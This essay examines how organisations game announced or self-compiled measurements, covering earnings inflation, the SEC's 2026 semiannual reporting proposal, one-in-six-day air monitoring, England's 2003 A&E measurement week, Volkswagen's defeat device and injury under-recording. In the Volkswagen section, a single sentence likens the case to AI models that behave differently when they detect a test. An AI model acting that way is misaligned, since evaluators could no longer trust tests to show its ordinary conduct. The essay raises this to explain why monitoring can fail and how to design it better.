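### Why managers may inflate results that fool nobody

In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989), the economist Jeremy Stein showed why managers can have reason to inflate current earnings even when professional investors know about the practice and adjust for it.

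In Stein's model, a manager can "borrow" profit from the next period, for example by offering discounts that bring sales forward, but the next period loses more than this one gains. Investors use the reported profit to estimate the company's future profits, but they cannot see how much the manager has borrowed. The manager cares partly about the company's real value and partly about today's share price.

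Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a company's underlying profit is $50 million and that borrowing *b* million dollars from next quarter's profit reduces that profit by *b* + *b*²/20 million. The company loses *b*²/20 million overall. Suppose too that each extra $1 million of reported profit raises the share price enough to be worth $0.4 million to the manager. The manager keeps borrowing until the marginal loss, *b*/10, reaches 0.4, which happens at *b* = 4. The company then reports $54 million this quarter, and the extra $4 million reduces next quarter's profit by $4.8 million.

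Investors who understand the manager's incentives subtract $4 million from the reported profit and correctly conclude that underlying profit is $50 million. But if the company honestly reported $50 million, investors would still subtract $4 million and conclude that underlying profit was only $46 million. The company would save $0.8 million, but the fall in the share price would cost the manager the equivalent of $1.6 million.

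So the manager inflates the figure, everyone knows it is inflated, and the company still loses $0.8 million. If it does this every quarter, it ends up reporting $49.2 million (50 + 4 − 4.8), less than the $50 million it would have reported if it had never started.

This result is theoretical and doesn't measure how large the waste is in practice. It depends on investors being unable to see the borrowing. If they could, an honest manager could prove their honesty, and the incentive would disappear. In Stein's model, investors don't remove the incentive by working out how much managers inflate earnings on average. Roychowdhury found less real manipulation at companies with more sophisticated investors, which fits the idea that closer monitoring helps.

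### Does reporting more often make things worse?

Each reporting date gives managers another target and another reason to shift profit between periods. It also gives investors an earlier chance to notice bad decisions. A model by Frank Gigler and colleagues (2014) includes both effects, so theory alone does not establish which is larger.

Longer reporting periods give companies fewer chances to shift profit from one period to another. In the first table's example, a half-yearly report would show a profit of $42 million whether or not the company had underestimated its unpaid bills in March. The company could still move profit from July to June, but it would have two such boundaries a year instead of four. The disadvantage is that a problem in January can stay hidden for longer. US companies have 40 or 45 days after the quarter ends to file a report, which an outside accountant has to review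 first. That review would take place by about mid-May with quarterly reports, but might not happen until August with half-yearly ones.

*Semiannual Reporting* (2026), a proposal by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to let companies report half-yearly, reviews much of the research. The best American evidence comes from the period between 1950 and the early 1970s, when US companies moved from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reports, some by choice and others because the SEC required it. Arthur Kraft and colleagues (2018) found that investment fell substantially when companies reported more often, and concluded that managers had become more short-sighted. Renhui Fu and colleagues (2020) found that innovation fell too.

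In 2012, however, Fu and a different group of colleagues had used much the same history to show benefits from more frequent reporting. It narrowed the information gap between investors and lowered the return that shareholders demanded, even when companies were required to report more often. Marty Butler and colleagues (2007) found that share prices reflected profits sooner in companies that chose to report more often, but they found no significant improvement in companies that the 1970 rule forced to do so. The SEC warns against drawing strong conclusions from these findings because investors, technology and markets have changed so much since then.

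Jürgen Ernstberger and colleagues (2017) studied companies in the European Union that had to switch from half-yearly to quarterly reports. They found more overproduction and deeper cuts in discretionary spending, two of the signs Roychowdhury had used to detect manipulation. This is the most relevant of the studies because it measures manipulation and not just investment. In Singapore, where only companies above a certain size had to report quarterly, Peter Kajüter and colleagues (2019) compared companies on either side of the threshold. They found that quarterly reporting reduced the value of the smaller companies without clearly improving information, but did not find that it made investment more short-sighted.

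The UK required quarterly reports for seven years, until 2014, and many British companies still report quarterly by choice, according to EIN Presswire's *The End of Quarterly Reporting in the United States?* A 2017 study for the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, found that the requirement had no statistically significant effect on how much companies invested. More analysts followed companies after the requirement began, and companies that stopped reporting quarterly after it ended lost analysts.

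This evidence against the idea that quarterly reports cause short-sightedness is weaker than it first appears, because the British "interim management statements" were much thinner than American quarterly reports. A company only had to explain important events and describe its financial position in general terms, and Suresh Nallareddy and colleagues (2021) found that many gave no sales or profit figures. A manager has little reason to cut research to hit a quarterly profit figure that the company does not publish. We can therefore learn little from the British experience about what would happen if American companies stopped publishing full quarterly accounts.

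Researchers agree more about what investors lose when companies report less often. Robert Stoumbos (2023) found that the information gap between investors grows steadily after each profit announcement and shrinks at the next one. With half-yearly reports, the gap is wider in the second half of each six-month period. Salman Arif and Emmanuel De George (2020) found that investors try to make up for the missing reports with other sources, such as the results of similar companies, but do not fully succeed. Using data from 49 countries, Andrei Filip and colleagues (2024) found that analysts forecast annual profits more accurately where quarterly reports were compulsory.

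The two groups of studies mostly measure different things, so they don't really contradict each other. Quarterly reports can give investors better information and also make managers more short-sighted. The evidence for better information seems somewhat stronger. The effect on managers is plausible, and the executives' own answers support it, but its size is uncertain and probably depends on what the report contains and how much of the managers' pay is tied to the report.

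### The SEC's 2026 proposal

American policy has changed several times. The SEC required some companies to report quarterly sales from 1946, dropped this in 1953, introduced short half-yearly reports in 1955 and replaced them with quarterly ones in 1970. President Trump called for half-yearly reports in 2018. According to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting*, the SEC then asked for public comments and held a discussion in 2019, but did not propose a rule. Trump repeated the call in September 2025.

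On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed letting each company choose whether to file three quarterly reports or one half-yearly report in addition to its annual report. The half-yearly report would require the same kinds of information as a quarterly report and have the same deadline of 40 or 45 days. According to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026), companies would choose by ticking a box on the annual report and could not switch during the year.

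This timing would also let most US companies know roughly how bad their first quarter was before deciding whether to report on it. They end their financial year in December and file the annual report in February or March, when the first quarter is largely over. Investors would presumably be suspicious of a sudden switch, which should discourage this, but a company with other good reasons to switch could pick a year with a bad first quarter.

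### The case for the option

The SEC estimates that three quarterly reports cost a company $330,000 a year and that one half-yearly report would cost $132,000, a saving of $198,000. In a 2019 survey by the Nasdaq stock exchange, companies spent an average of about $335,000 per quarter on quarterly reporting, but the median was $75,000 because a few very large spenders raised the average. The typical company may therefore save much less than the SEC's figure, although even a modest saving could matter to a small company.

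In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting* (2026), SEC chair Paul Atkins argues that rigid rules have stopped companies and their investors from choosing the reporting frequency that suits them. He wants semiannual reporting to encourage more companies to go public. The saving from reporting less often seems too small to have much effect. The SEC's own document cites an estimate by Michael Ewens and colleagues (2024) that regulatory costs explain only about 7% of the decline in the likelihood of companies going public since 2000.

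The argument from flexibility is stronger. Investors in a young drug company with no sales care about its clinical trials, and they may learn very little from its quarterly accounts. The CFA Institute reports that drug and biotechnology companies have made this point, and property companies a similar one about their longer business cycles.

Supporters also point out that the formal quarterly report often repeats old news. Larger companies publish a separate earnings release for about 92% of their quarterly reports, often some days earlier, and one study found that share prices then barely react to the report itself. Rice Business' *10-Q Rarely Breaks Earnings News So Why Keep It* argues that the reports should therefore be optional but not abolished, since they still provide a standardised record that an accountant has reviewed. Without the formal report, companies would have much more freedom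 to choose which figures to release. Smaller companies publish earnings releases for only 56% of their quarterly reports, so their investors would have less other information to rely on.

### The case against it

Most of the organised investor groups that commented want to keep quarterly reports compulsory. The Council of Institutional Investors argues in its *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026) that the reports benefit companies and markets as well as investors. *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) describes similar objections from groups representing financial advisers and analysts, who expect wider information gaps and higher costs for clients.

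The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation doubts that less frequent reporting would cure short-sightedness, which it attributes to a complex mix of market forces that the change may not affect (CCMR 2026). In an investor survey published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 85% of respondents said that managers' pay and incentives mattered significantly more for long-term decisions than a 90-day change in reporting frequency. Investors have an interest in receiving more information, but their answer is consistent with Stein's model, in which short-sightedness starts with managers who care about today's share price.

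Shadow SEC (2026), a statement by a group of academics who comment on SEC policy, makes the best legal point, which is that US companies have no general duty to announce important new information promptly. They must report certain specified events, such as a bankruptcy, but otherwise the periodic report is the main safeguard. Listed companies in the UK and the EU do have such a duty, and it remained in place when those countries dropped quarterly reports. The common argument that the US would merely be catching up with Europe is therefore rather misleading.

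Less frequent reporting could also help wrongdoers. Arif told Michigan Public (2025) that investors would have fewer chances to scrutinise the numbers, which could lead to illegal activity. The SEC accepts that insiders would know more than outsiders for longer, and that reviewers might find accounting errors later.

A more technical problem concerns the SEC's headline estimate. MFA (2026), an analysis for a trade association of hedge funds and similar investors, summarises it as yearly benefits of $394 million against costs of $159 million. These figures look like a verdict on the whole proposal, but they are almost entirely paperwork. The SEC assumes about 1,195 half-yearly reports a year, which would mean that a fifth of the 5,976 affected companies switch:

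| Item | Calculation | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly reports no longer filed | 1,195 × $330,000 | 394 |
| New half-yearly reports | 1,195 × $132,000 | 158 |
| Ticking or not ticking the box | about 8,800 forms × $123 | 1 |

The net benefit of about $235 million is what companies would save on forms. It excludes any gain from better long-term decisions and the costs to investors, which the SEC discusses but does not estimate in dollars, so it does not show whether the public would be better off. Four professors at the Wharton business school were more critical in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026), concluding that the proposal overstates the benefits of half-yearly reporting and understates its harms.

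In practice the change may be smaller than either side suggests. Mondaq predicts that most large and medium-sized companies will keep reporting quarterly, because investors expect it and lenders often require it by contract. Small companies that few analysts cover are the most likely to switch, and outsiders already know the least about them.

The SEC took comments until 6 July 2026 and has not adopted the rule. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), published on 23 November, still describes it as a proposal. The firm expects final versions of the SEC's disclosure reforms in early 2027 but doubts whether they would outlast the current administration. As of December 2026, US companies must still file all three quarterly reports.

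## Measurement on announced days: air pollution, emergency departments and diesel cars

Unlike a quarter's profit, many safety measurements cover only a few days or a short test, because continuous measurement costs more. If a factory or hospital knows which days will be measured, outsiders need another source of information about the other days.

### Air monitors that run one day in six

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on particulate matter, the fine particles in smoke, dust and exhaust. Most monitoring sites draw air through a filter, which staff collect and send to a laboratory. The EPA estimated in 1993 that this costs about $41,000 a year per site if done daily and $21,000 if done every sixth day. The EPA therefore lets many sites run one day in six, and it publishes the dates before the year begins.

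Counties have a lot to lose from bad readings. If a county exceeds the limits, its factories face more inspections and larger fines, and new plants there must install the cleanest technology whatever it costs. If it stays over the limits, the EPA can block almost all of the county's federal highway money.

In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to see what happened on the other five days. A NASA satellite passes over the US at about 10:30 each morning and estimates how many particles are in the air from how much sunlight they block. Zou matched its readings with the calendar for 1,193 monitoring sites from 2001 to 2013.

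The air around these sites was 1.6% more polluted on unmonitored days, a difference about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. Pollution stayed level over the five unmonitored days and dropped sharply on the sixth. Since a six-day cycle moves through all the days of the week, ordinary weekly routines can't explain the drop. Zou also checked places where nobody had a reason to respond to the calendar:

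| Monitoring sites | Extra pollution on unmonitored days |
|---|---|
| One day in six | 1.6% |
| One day in three | under 0.3%, not statistically significant |
| Every day | none detectable |
| Mostly one day in six, for pollutants with no legal limit | none detectable |
| 490 one-in-six sites that later closed, while open | 2.1% |
| The same places after the sites closed | none detectable |

These checks make it very hard to explain the gap by anything except the monitoring schedule.

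The gap was largest in counties at risk of breaking the rules. It exceeded 7% when a county's average for the previous month was above 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the limit for the long-run average. There was no detectable gap when recent pollution was far below the limit.

A 7% gap can hide a breach of the legal limit. Suppose a monitor records an average of 14.5 micrograms, which is within the limit, but the five unmonitored days in every six are 7% worse, at about 15.5. The true average is then about 15.3, which is over the limit. This example is extreme, because real gaps of that size came and went, and the satellite does not measure exactly what the filters do. Averaging helps less here than it does with banks, because the three-year average used for the limit included only days announced in advance.

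### Who cleans the air on monitored days

The satellite data can show that the air was cleaner but not who caused this. Zou doubts that factories coordinated it among themselves, especially in places with many polluters, because they do not usually see the previous month's readings. Local governments do see those readings, and they bear part of the penalties for exceeding the limits.

The most direct evidence comes from public warnings. When local agencies expect bad air, they can declare an "Action Day" and ask people to drive less and save energy. Zou examined 6,232 of these warnings and found that agencies were about 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. Agencies have some discretion over when to issue warnings, so the pattern suggests that some officials took the monitoring schedule into account.

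But the warnings cannot explain much of the gap. Agencies issued them on only about 1% of days, so a 10% increase means one extra warning per thousand monitored days. Even if every warning cut pollution by a tenth, the extra ones would lower average pollution on monitored days by only about 0.01%. The extra warnings matter more as a sign that officials respond to the schedule, perhaps in other ways that are harder to observe.

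Counties with unusually large gaps were more likely to have many jobs in mining or making wood products. Wood plants run at only about 60% of capacity, so they can presumably stop for a day and catch up later. Coal power plants emit far more particles in total, but many run around the clock, and slowing them down for a day would be expensive.

When monitors closed, pollution rose on the days they had monitored and hardly changed on the others. Zou concludes that polluters mostly cut back for the day and did not make up for it later. This is plausible but not certain, because if polluters had spread the postponed work over the next five days, pollution would have risen by only about 0.3% on each, which would be difficult to detect.

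In either case, the improvement was real but temporary. Zou found no sign that anyone had falsified the readings, and people near the monitors breathed slightly cleaner air one day in six. The satellite showed the pattern because it recorded all six days and was not part of enforcement.

Some agencies may even have shut down monitors when forecasts predicted bad air. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested more than 1,300 monitors for this pattern and found clusters of suspicious ones in 14 metropolitan areas. If agencies did this deliberately, they concealed pollution without reducing it.

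### A good week in English emergency departments

In 2003 the British government wanted emergency departments in England to deal with at least 90% of patients within four hours, counting from arrival until the patient went home or reached a hospital bed. It measured their performance over one week starting on 24 March, and it warned them in advance, as Mayor (2003), in *Hospitals take short term measures to meet targets*, reported at the time. Chief executives had reason to care about the result. The four-hour wait was one of the key targets behind each hospital trust's annual star rating, and those whose trusts failed key targets risked losing their jobs, according to Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*

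*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes hospitals bringing in extra staff and cancelling planned operations for the period of measurement. Much of the evidence comes from the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, which surveyed consultants in 95 of England's 207 emergency departments. The health management magazine HSJ (2003) reported that 72% of these departments had made exceptional arrangements for the measurement week. Nearly 60% used more agency staff, 23% had staff work double or extended shifts, and 16% cancelled operations, which freed beds for emergency patients.

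The share of these departments that met the target rose from 55% in the week before monitoring to 85% in the monitored week. A week later it had fallen to 65% according to HSJ, or 63% according to *Hospitals hit waiting target* (Laurance, 2003).

The government disputed this account. In Parliament, a health minister, David Lammy, objected that the BMA had heard from only some doctors and had not covered every trust, and said that average performance had improved again in April (Hansard, 2003). The first objection is reasonable, since consultants who disliked the target may have been more likely to reply. But average performance could have improved in April even if it dropped after the monitored week. It had been rising for months, and even the BMA's figures for the week after were better than those for the week before.

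*Effectiveness of measures to reduce emergency department waiting times*, by Munro, Mason and Nicholl, provides better evidence. It combined a survey of 111 departments with waiting times held by the Department of Health. About a third of the departments had changed nothing for the week. The rest had taken measures such as adding hours for senior doctors (39%) or assigning someone to watch the four-hour limit (37%). The more measures a department took, the more its waiting times improved, and no single measure clearly mattered most. This is what one would expect if the improvement came from temporary effort.

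So patients who arrived that week did get faster treatment, partly because hospitals cancelled other patients' operations. The president of the emergency doctors' association told HSJ that the week had proved what departments could do with enough resources, and that it was "depressing and demoralising" to see the resources disappear again.

There was probably some concealment as well. A third of the consultants who answered the BMA did not believe the official figure for their own department. Bevan and Hood also list tricks that hospitals used around this time to meet waiting targets in general. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were sure of seeing them within four hours. Others put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds, which helped with a separate target for admitting patients. In 2002–03, official figures showed that 139 of 158 hospital trusts dealt with 90%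 of patients within four hours, but in an independent survey only 69% of patients said they had been dealt with in that time.

The practice came to light mainly because so many people took part. Hundreds of doctors and nurses worked the extra shifts, and their union asked them about it within weeks. The departments also had their own records, so satellite data weren't needed to check them. The chair of the BMA's emergency committee told Mayor that most departments had computer systems and already sent weekly figures to the government, which could have used those instead of measuring performance in a special week.

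The announced week in March 2003 gave a poor picture of ordinary performance, but the target behind it seems to have done some lasting good. *NHS improved emergency waiting times during this winter* (Mayor, 2004) reports that departments dealt with more than 90% of patients within four hours throughout the following winter, compared with 80% the winter before. The official figures may overstate the improvement, but patients noticed a change too. The share who reported waiting less than four hours had risen from 69% to 77% by 2004–05, when the official figure was 96%. *Lessons from the 4-hour standard in England for Australia* also concludes that the standard shortened stays, despite some gaming.

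### Volkswagen's test-recognising software

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which harm health. In 2006, Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter American limits on these emissions. According to the US Department of Justice, they came to believe they could not meet the limits with a car that enough Americans would want to buy, and decided to use software to cheat the test.

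The cars had working emission controls, but using them fully had drawbacks. One control feeds some exhaust back into the engine, which cuts nitrogen oxides but creates more soot. A filter catches the soot and eventually wears out. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues) cites a legal complaint alleging that Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, when the rules required 120,000. Weakening the controls on the road reduced this wear.

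To switch between the two modes, the car had to detect when it was being tested. Regulators test cars in a laboratory on rollers, which let the wheels turn while the car stays still. A driver follows a fixed speed pattern, second by second. The main American city test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. These details are public so that any laboratory can repeat the test and get a comparable result.

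They also made the test easy to recognise. The software tracked several conditions, including how long the car had been running and how far it had gone. In a test, the distance after any given number of seconds is known in advance. On a real road, traffic lights and other cars soon make the distance differ from that pattern. When the software detected no test, it turned down some of the emissions controls.

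According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, cars with this software met the standard in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. That figure applies to the smaller engines, while the 3-litre models emitted up to nine times the limit. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles with such software in the US, from model years 2009 to 2016.

The cars really were cleaner for half an hour on the rollers, but the improvement was temporary and Volkswagen concealed the reason for it. According to the ICCT, a research group on clean transport, American rules require carmakers to list every device that adjusts the emission controls, with the conditions it senses and a justification (ICCT, 2016). An honest entry for this software would have ended the application, because the EPA does not approve cars with "defeat devices", which weaken emission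 controls in normal driving without an accepted reason such as protecting the engine. The US Department of Justice announced that Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, to importing cars using false statements and to obstruction of justice for destroying documents. The company agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties.

### How outsiders found it, and what changed

The official test could not have exposed the software, because the cars passed it. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working with the ICCT, measured emissions from diesel cars on the road and found far more nitrogen oxides than the laboratory results implied. The EPA and California's air regulator then pressed Volkswagen for an explanation. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the company admitted in September 2015 that its cars had a second set of engine settings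 meant only for certification tests. The first of these cars were from model year 2009, so the method had worked for about six years.

Other carmakers may have used similar methods. Contag and colleagues analysed 926 versions of the software for one widely used engine computer and found potential defeat devices in 406 of them. These are software versions rather than car models, so the count doesn't show what share of diesel models cheated. The researchers also found a simpler, timer-based device in the Fiat 500X.

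Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015) reported that, a week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told manufacturers it would add checks for defeat devices to its own testing. The European Union went further, requiring new car models since September 2017 to pass a test on public roads as well as one in the laboratory. Road tests are harder to recognise because traffic and weather vary, but a carmaker could still try to detect them, since the rules have to define what counts as a valid trip.

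Researchers can also look for such software by changing the laboratory test slightly. ICCT (2019) describes tests on two cars in which small changes in air temperature caused large increases in emissions. Some of the cars' behaviour also seemed to depend on how long the test lasted and how testers had prepared the car. A car without such software may pollute somewhat more on a colder day, but there is no obvious reason for its behaviour to change just after the official test would have ended.

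### Knowing the date and recognising the test

Hospital managers could prepare for the monitored week because they knew its date. The week was otherwise like any other, so they could not have prepared for one picked afterwards. Bevan and Hood recommend this kind of uncertainty. They suggest that a regulator could publish its method for choosing what to measure, and later the results, without revealing the choice in advance.

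Testing on surprise dates would not have caught Volkswagen, because its software could detect the standard test whenever it was run. AI models that behave differently when they detect a test pose the same problem. A regulator has to make the test look like ordinary use, measure ordinary use directly, or inspect the software.

Random dates are not always practical, even where they would help. Zou notes that filter-based air monitoring needs a lot of fieldwork, so staff must know the dates beforehand, and local governments that help coordinate the response might then tell polluters. Measuring more often avoids that problem. The gap was much smaller at sites that ran every third day, although Zou still found a significant response at those far from any daily monitor. Continuous monitors would eliminate unmonitored days, but at the rate of replacement when Zou was writing, the network for the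 finest particles would not be fully continuous until 2035.

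## Workplace injury and mine safety figures that companies compile themselves

Injury rates seldom get an outside check like the one satellites could provide for air quality on days when the official monitors were off. In the US, employers keep the log of injuries, decide which cases belong in it and calculate the rate themselves.

### How an injury rate is built

OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, requires employers with more than 10 workers to keep a log of work-related injuries and illnesses, except in certain low-risk industries. A case is "recordable" if it leads to death, loss of consciousness, days off work, restricted duties, a transfer to another job, or medical treatment beyond first aid. Significant conditions that a doctor diagnoses also count.

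The employer has seven days to enter a case. After the year ends, it reviews the log, certifies a summary and posts the summary at the workplace from 1 February to 30 April. Some employers must also send data to OSHA by 2 March.

The injury rate is the number of recordable cases times 200,000, divided by the total hours employees worked. A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours in a year, so a rate of 4 means roughly four cases per hundred full-time workers.

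Suppose a factory has 250 employees, who work 500,000 hours in a year and have 12 recordable cases:

| What the factory does | Cases | Hours | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts correctly | 12 | 500,000 | 4.8 |
| Classes three cases as first aid | 9 | 500,000 | 3.6 |
| Counts four weeks of paid leave as hours worked | 12 | 540,000 | 4.4 |
| Does both | 9 | 540,000 | 3.3 |
| Gives its most dangerous work to self-employed contractors | 8 | 450,000 | 3.6 |

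Using contractors lowers the rate because employers don't have to record injuries to self-employed people. The work is as dangerous as before.

Reclassifying cases is the most powerful way to lower a reported injury rate. If a factory has twelve recordable cases, removing three cuts its rate by a quarter, and it would have to add a third more hours to get the same result. A small difference in treatment can also decide whether a case is recordable. If a doctor closes a cut with stitches, it is recordable, but if the doctor uses adhesive strips, it counts as first aid.

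### What government audits found

In the mid-2000s, OSHA audited about 250 of the roughly 130,000 worksites in high-hazard industries each year. An analysis of these audits estimated that employers' injury logs were over 90% accurate. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009), a review by the US Congress's audit office, gives reasons to doubt that figure. Inspectors interviewed workers in only about half of the audits, and all their other evidence came from the employer. They also arrived about two years after the injuries, when many of the workers had left or forgotten the details.

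OSHA then ran a special inspection programme from 2009 to 2012 and found recordkeeping violations in close to half of the facilities it inspected, according to *Under-recording of work-related injuries and illnesses* (Fagan and Hodgson, 2017). This contradicts the earlier result less than it seems to, because the earlier figure counts cases and this one counts workplaces. If each of a site's 12 cases has a 5% chance of being wrong, its log will be 95% accurate on average, but 46% of such sites will have at least one error.

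Fagan and Hodgson also concluded that the lower a workplace's reported injury rate, the more likely it was to be under-recording injuries. If a regulator uses reported rates to decide where to send inspectors, as OSHA did, a hazardous workplace could avoid a visit by recording too few of its injuries.

A US appeals court has since made late audits even less useful. It ruled that OSHA could not cite an employer for failing to record an injury if the failure was more than six months old. OSHA had previously gone back up to five years. An audit two years after an injury would therefore come too late for OSHA to penalize the employer for not recording it.

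### What other records show

Researchers can also compare employers' reports with records kept for other purposes, such as claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees. *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data* (Wiatrowski, 2014) reviews studies that matched these claims to the national injury survey, which draws on employers' logs. The studies estimate that the survey misses 20% to 70% of cases, depending on the state and the method. In one state, the survey captured 49% of cases at firms with a single site and 41% at firms with several. In another, the figures were 77% and 62%.

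These estimates are rough because some of the studies could use only about a quarter of the survey's cases and the two systems follow different rules. For example, an employee injured while making lunch may qualify for compensation in some states, but the injury does not belong in the log. Compensation records also have gaps. *Analyzing Workers’ Compensation Claims and Payments* cites a six-state study that found the survey missed almost 340,000 injuries that caused lost work time, the compensation systems missed over 180,000, and about 69,000 appeared in neither.

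The survey also tends to miss more injuries from late in the year, perhaps because data collection starts soon after New Year, before employers have entered every case. An employer could exploit this by delaying its December entries, but Wiatrowski gives no evidence that any did so deliberately.

Severe injuries provide a cleaner test because employers have less room to argue about what counts. Since 2015, Michigan employers have had to report within 24 hours, with few exceptions, any acute work injury that puts someone in hospital overnight. *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization* (Reilly, Wang and Rosenman, 2022) compared these reports with records from all 134 hospitals in the state. Together, the two sources identified 2,887 such workers from 2016 to 2018. Employers had reported 1,260 of them, or 43.6%.

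Even the 43.6% figure may overstate how fully employers report, because the total includes workers whom only employers reported. Employers had reported 611 (27%) of the 2,238 workers in the hospitals' reports.

Much of this was probably due to ignorance of a fairly new rule, since companies with 10 or fewer employees complied least and those with at least 250 complied most. It still mattered, because when inspectors visited 465 of the workplaces, 53% had not yet fixed the hazard.

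### Treatment that keeps an injury off the log

Some under-recording is deliberate. GAO surveyed a representative sample of doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who specialise in occupational health. More than a third said company officials or workers had asked them for treatment that was inadequate for the injury but would keep it off the log. Just over half said they had felt pressure from company officials to play down injuries. One described a manager who took an injured worker from one provider to another until one certified that first aid was enough.

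Giving an injured worker only first aid to keep the reported injury count down is arguably worse than making a false entry. The log is technically correct, so an auditor who compares it with the medical file finds nothing wrong. This is real activity manipulation, because the company changes the treatment itself, and it harms the worker.

Employers benefit from a low injury rate because injuries raise their insurance premiums and a high rate can lose them contracts. Workers may also keep quiet about injuries. Two-thirds of the practitioners had seen workers who feared punishment for reporting one. Many employers also give prizes to workers at sites with few recorded injuries. Most practitioners thought these schemes encouraged people to work safely, but more than three-quarters also thought they sometimes led workers to hide injuries.

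Honest confusion also causes errors in the log. Some employers mistakenly apply their state's workers' compensation rules to it, and many are unsure who should record injuries to contract workers. The research that Wiatrowski reviews found many contributing factors and no single main cause.

### Injuries at companies that just meet earnings forecasts

Pressure over one reported number can also harm what another measures. Companies sometimes cut spending to reach a quarterly profit target, including spending that keeps workers safe.

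Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure*, matched OSHA injury data to the earnings of 868 US companies from 2002 to 2011, for a total of 35,350 yearly observations of individual workplaces. About one employee in 24 suffered an injury or illness in a year at companies that met or just beat analysts' forecasts, compared with about one in 27 at companies that missed the forecast or beat it comfortably. For a company with 10,000 employees, the difference is about 46 cases a year. After controlling for other factors, they estimated the gap at 5% to 15%.

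*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) suggests that managers at companies that narrowly met earnings forecasts made people work faster or longer, or cut spending on things like training and maintenance. The data support both possibilities, since higher output per employee and deeper spending cuts were each associated with more injuries at these companies.

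The result is a correlation, and not every company that only just meets a forecast has manipulated anything. The injury data are also yearly, so they cannot show whether accidents clustered before the end of a quarter. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found that companies with more analysts following them had lower injury rates, apparently because analysts act as outside monitors. Both findings could be true, since analysts also set the forecasts that companies try to meet.

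Caskey and Ozel found a weaker effect in heavily unionised industries, in states with expensive workers' compensation and at companies with large government contracts. They think managers take more care where injuries cost more. But GAO lists insurance costs and contract bids among the reasons employers leave injuries out of the log, so some of these employers may have had just as many injuries and recorded fewer of them. The union result is more convincing, because a union makes it easier for workers to report an injury.

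### Mine safety records in financial reports

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a section of the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banking. The section requires mine owners that report to the SEC to list severe safety citations, proposed penalties, related legal actions and deaths in their quarterly and annual reports. If an inspector finds an imminent danger, the owner must also announce it within four business days.

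The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which inspects mines, already published all of this information online, usually within a day. But it listed each mine separately, often under a subsidiary's name, so working out a whole company's record took effort.

In *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, a 2016 working paper published in a journal in 2017, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues tested whether repeating the information made a difference. They compared mines whose owners had to follow the rule with mines whose owners did not report to the SEC, before and after the rule took effect. Their analysis of citations covered 2,726 mines in the first group and 23,533 in the second, using data from 2002 to 2013.

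Relative to the other mines, those under the rule had 11% fewer citations per hour of inspection and 13% fewer injuries per hour worked. Their coal output per hour worked also fell by 7.1%. Christensen and colleagues estimate that this raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue. (Some summaries, including Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, give 0.9% as the fall in productivity itself, but this is the cost figure.)

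The lost output is good evidence that mines changed how they worked, because a company that had only stopped recording injuries would have no reason to dig less coal per hour. *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* (2020) found a similar trade-off after inspectors charged coal mines with "flagrant" violations, which carry fines of up to $220,000. Injuries fell by 20% and productivity by 6%, and the lost output was worth 1.3 times the savings from fewer injuries.

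The two groups of mines had different types of owner, which could complicate the comparison. Gilje and Wittry (2022), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found that coal mines owned by listed companies were more productive but less safe than privately owned ones. A lasting difference like this would not explain the result, which is based on changes within each mine. Listed companies could still have reacted more strongly to the disaster itself, but the two groups had moved in parallel before 2010, even after another deadly accident led to a new safety law in 2006 that covered every mine.

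Investors seem to be part of the explanation. Before the rule, share prices did not react detectably when MSHA posted an imminent danger order on its website. Afterwards, they fell by 0.7% on average over five days, although this estimate is only weakly significant. Three-quarters of the companies never had to make an urgent announcement, so the regular reports may have mattered too, but the study does not separate the two effects.

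### Why inspectors' records are harder to manipulate

Inspectors from the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) decide what counts as a violation and how severe it is, so a mine owner can't reclassify a citation the way a factory manager can reclassify an injury to improve the injury rate. Inspectors visit surface mines at least twice a year and underground mines at least four times. Anyone can check a company's report against the citations on MSHA's website, and the company must report severe citations even if it considers them too small to matter to investors.

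Inspectors can still be lenient. Christensen and colleagues mention a study in which restaurant hygiene inspectors became more likely to award scores just above a grade boundary once customers could see the grades. A mine inspector could similarly downgrade a severe citation to a minor one, which the company does not have to disclose. If downgrading explained the fall in severe citations, minor ones should have increased, but they fell as well. Severe citations may have fallen slightly more, so a little downgrading is possible.

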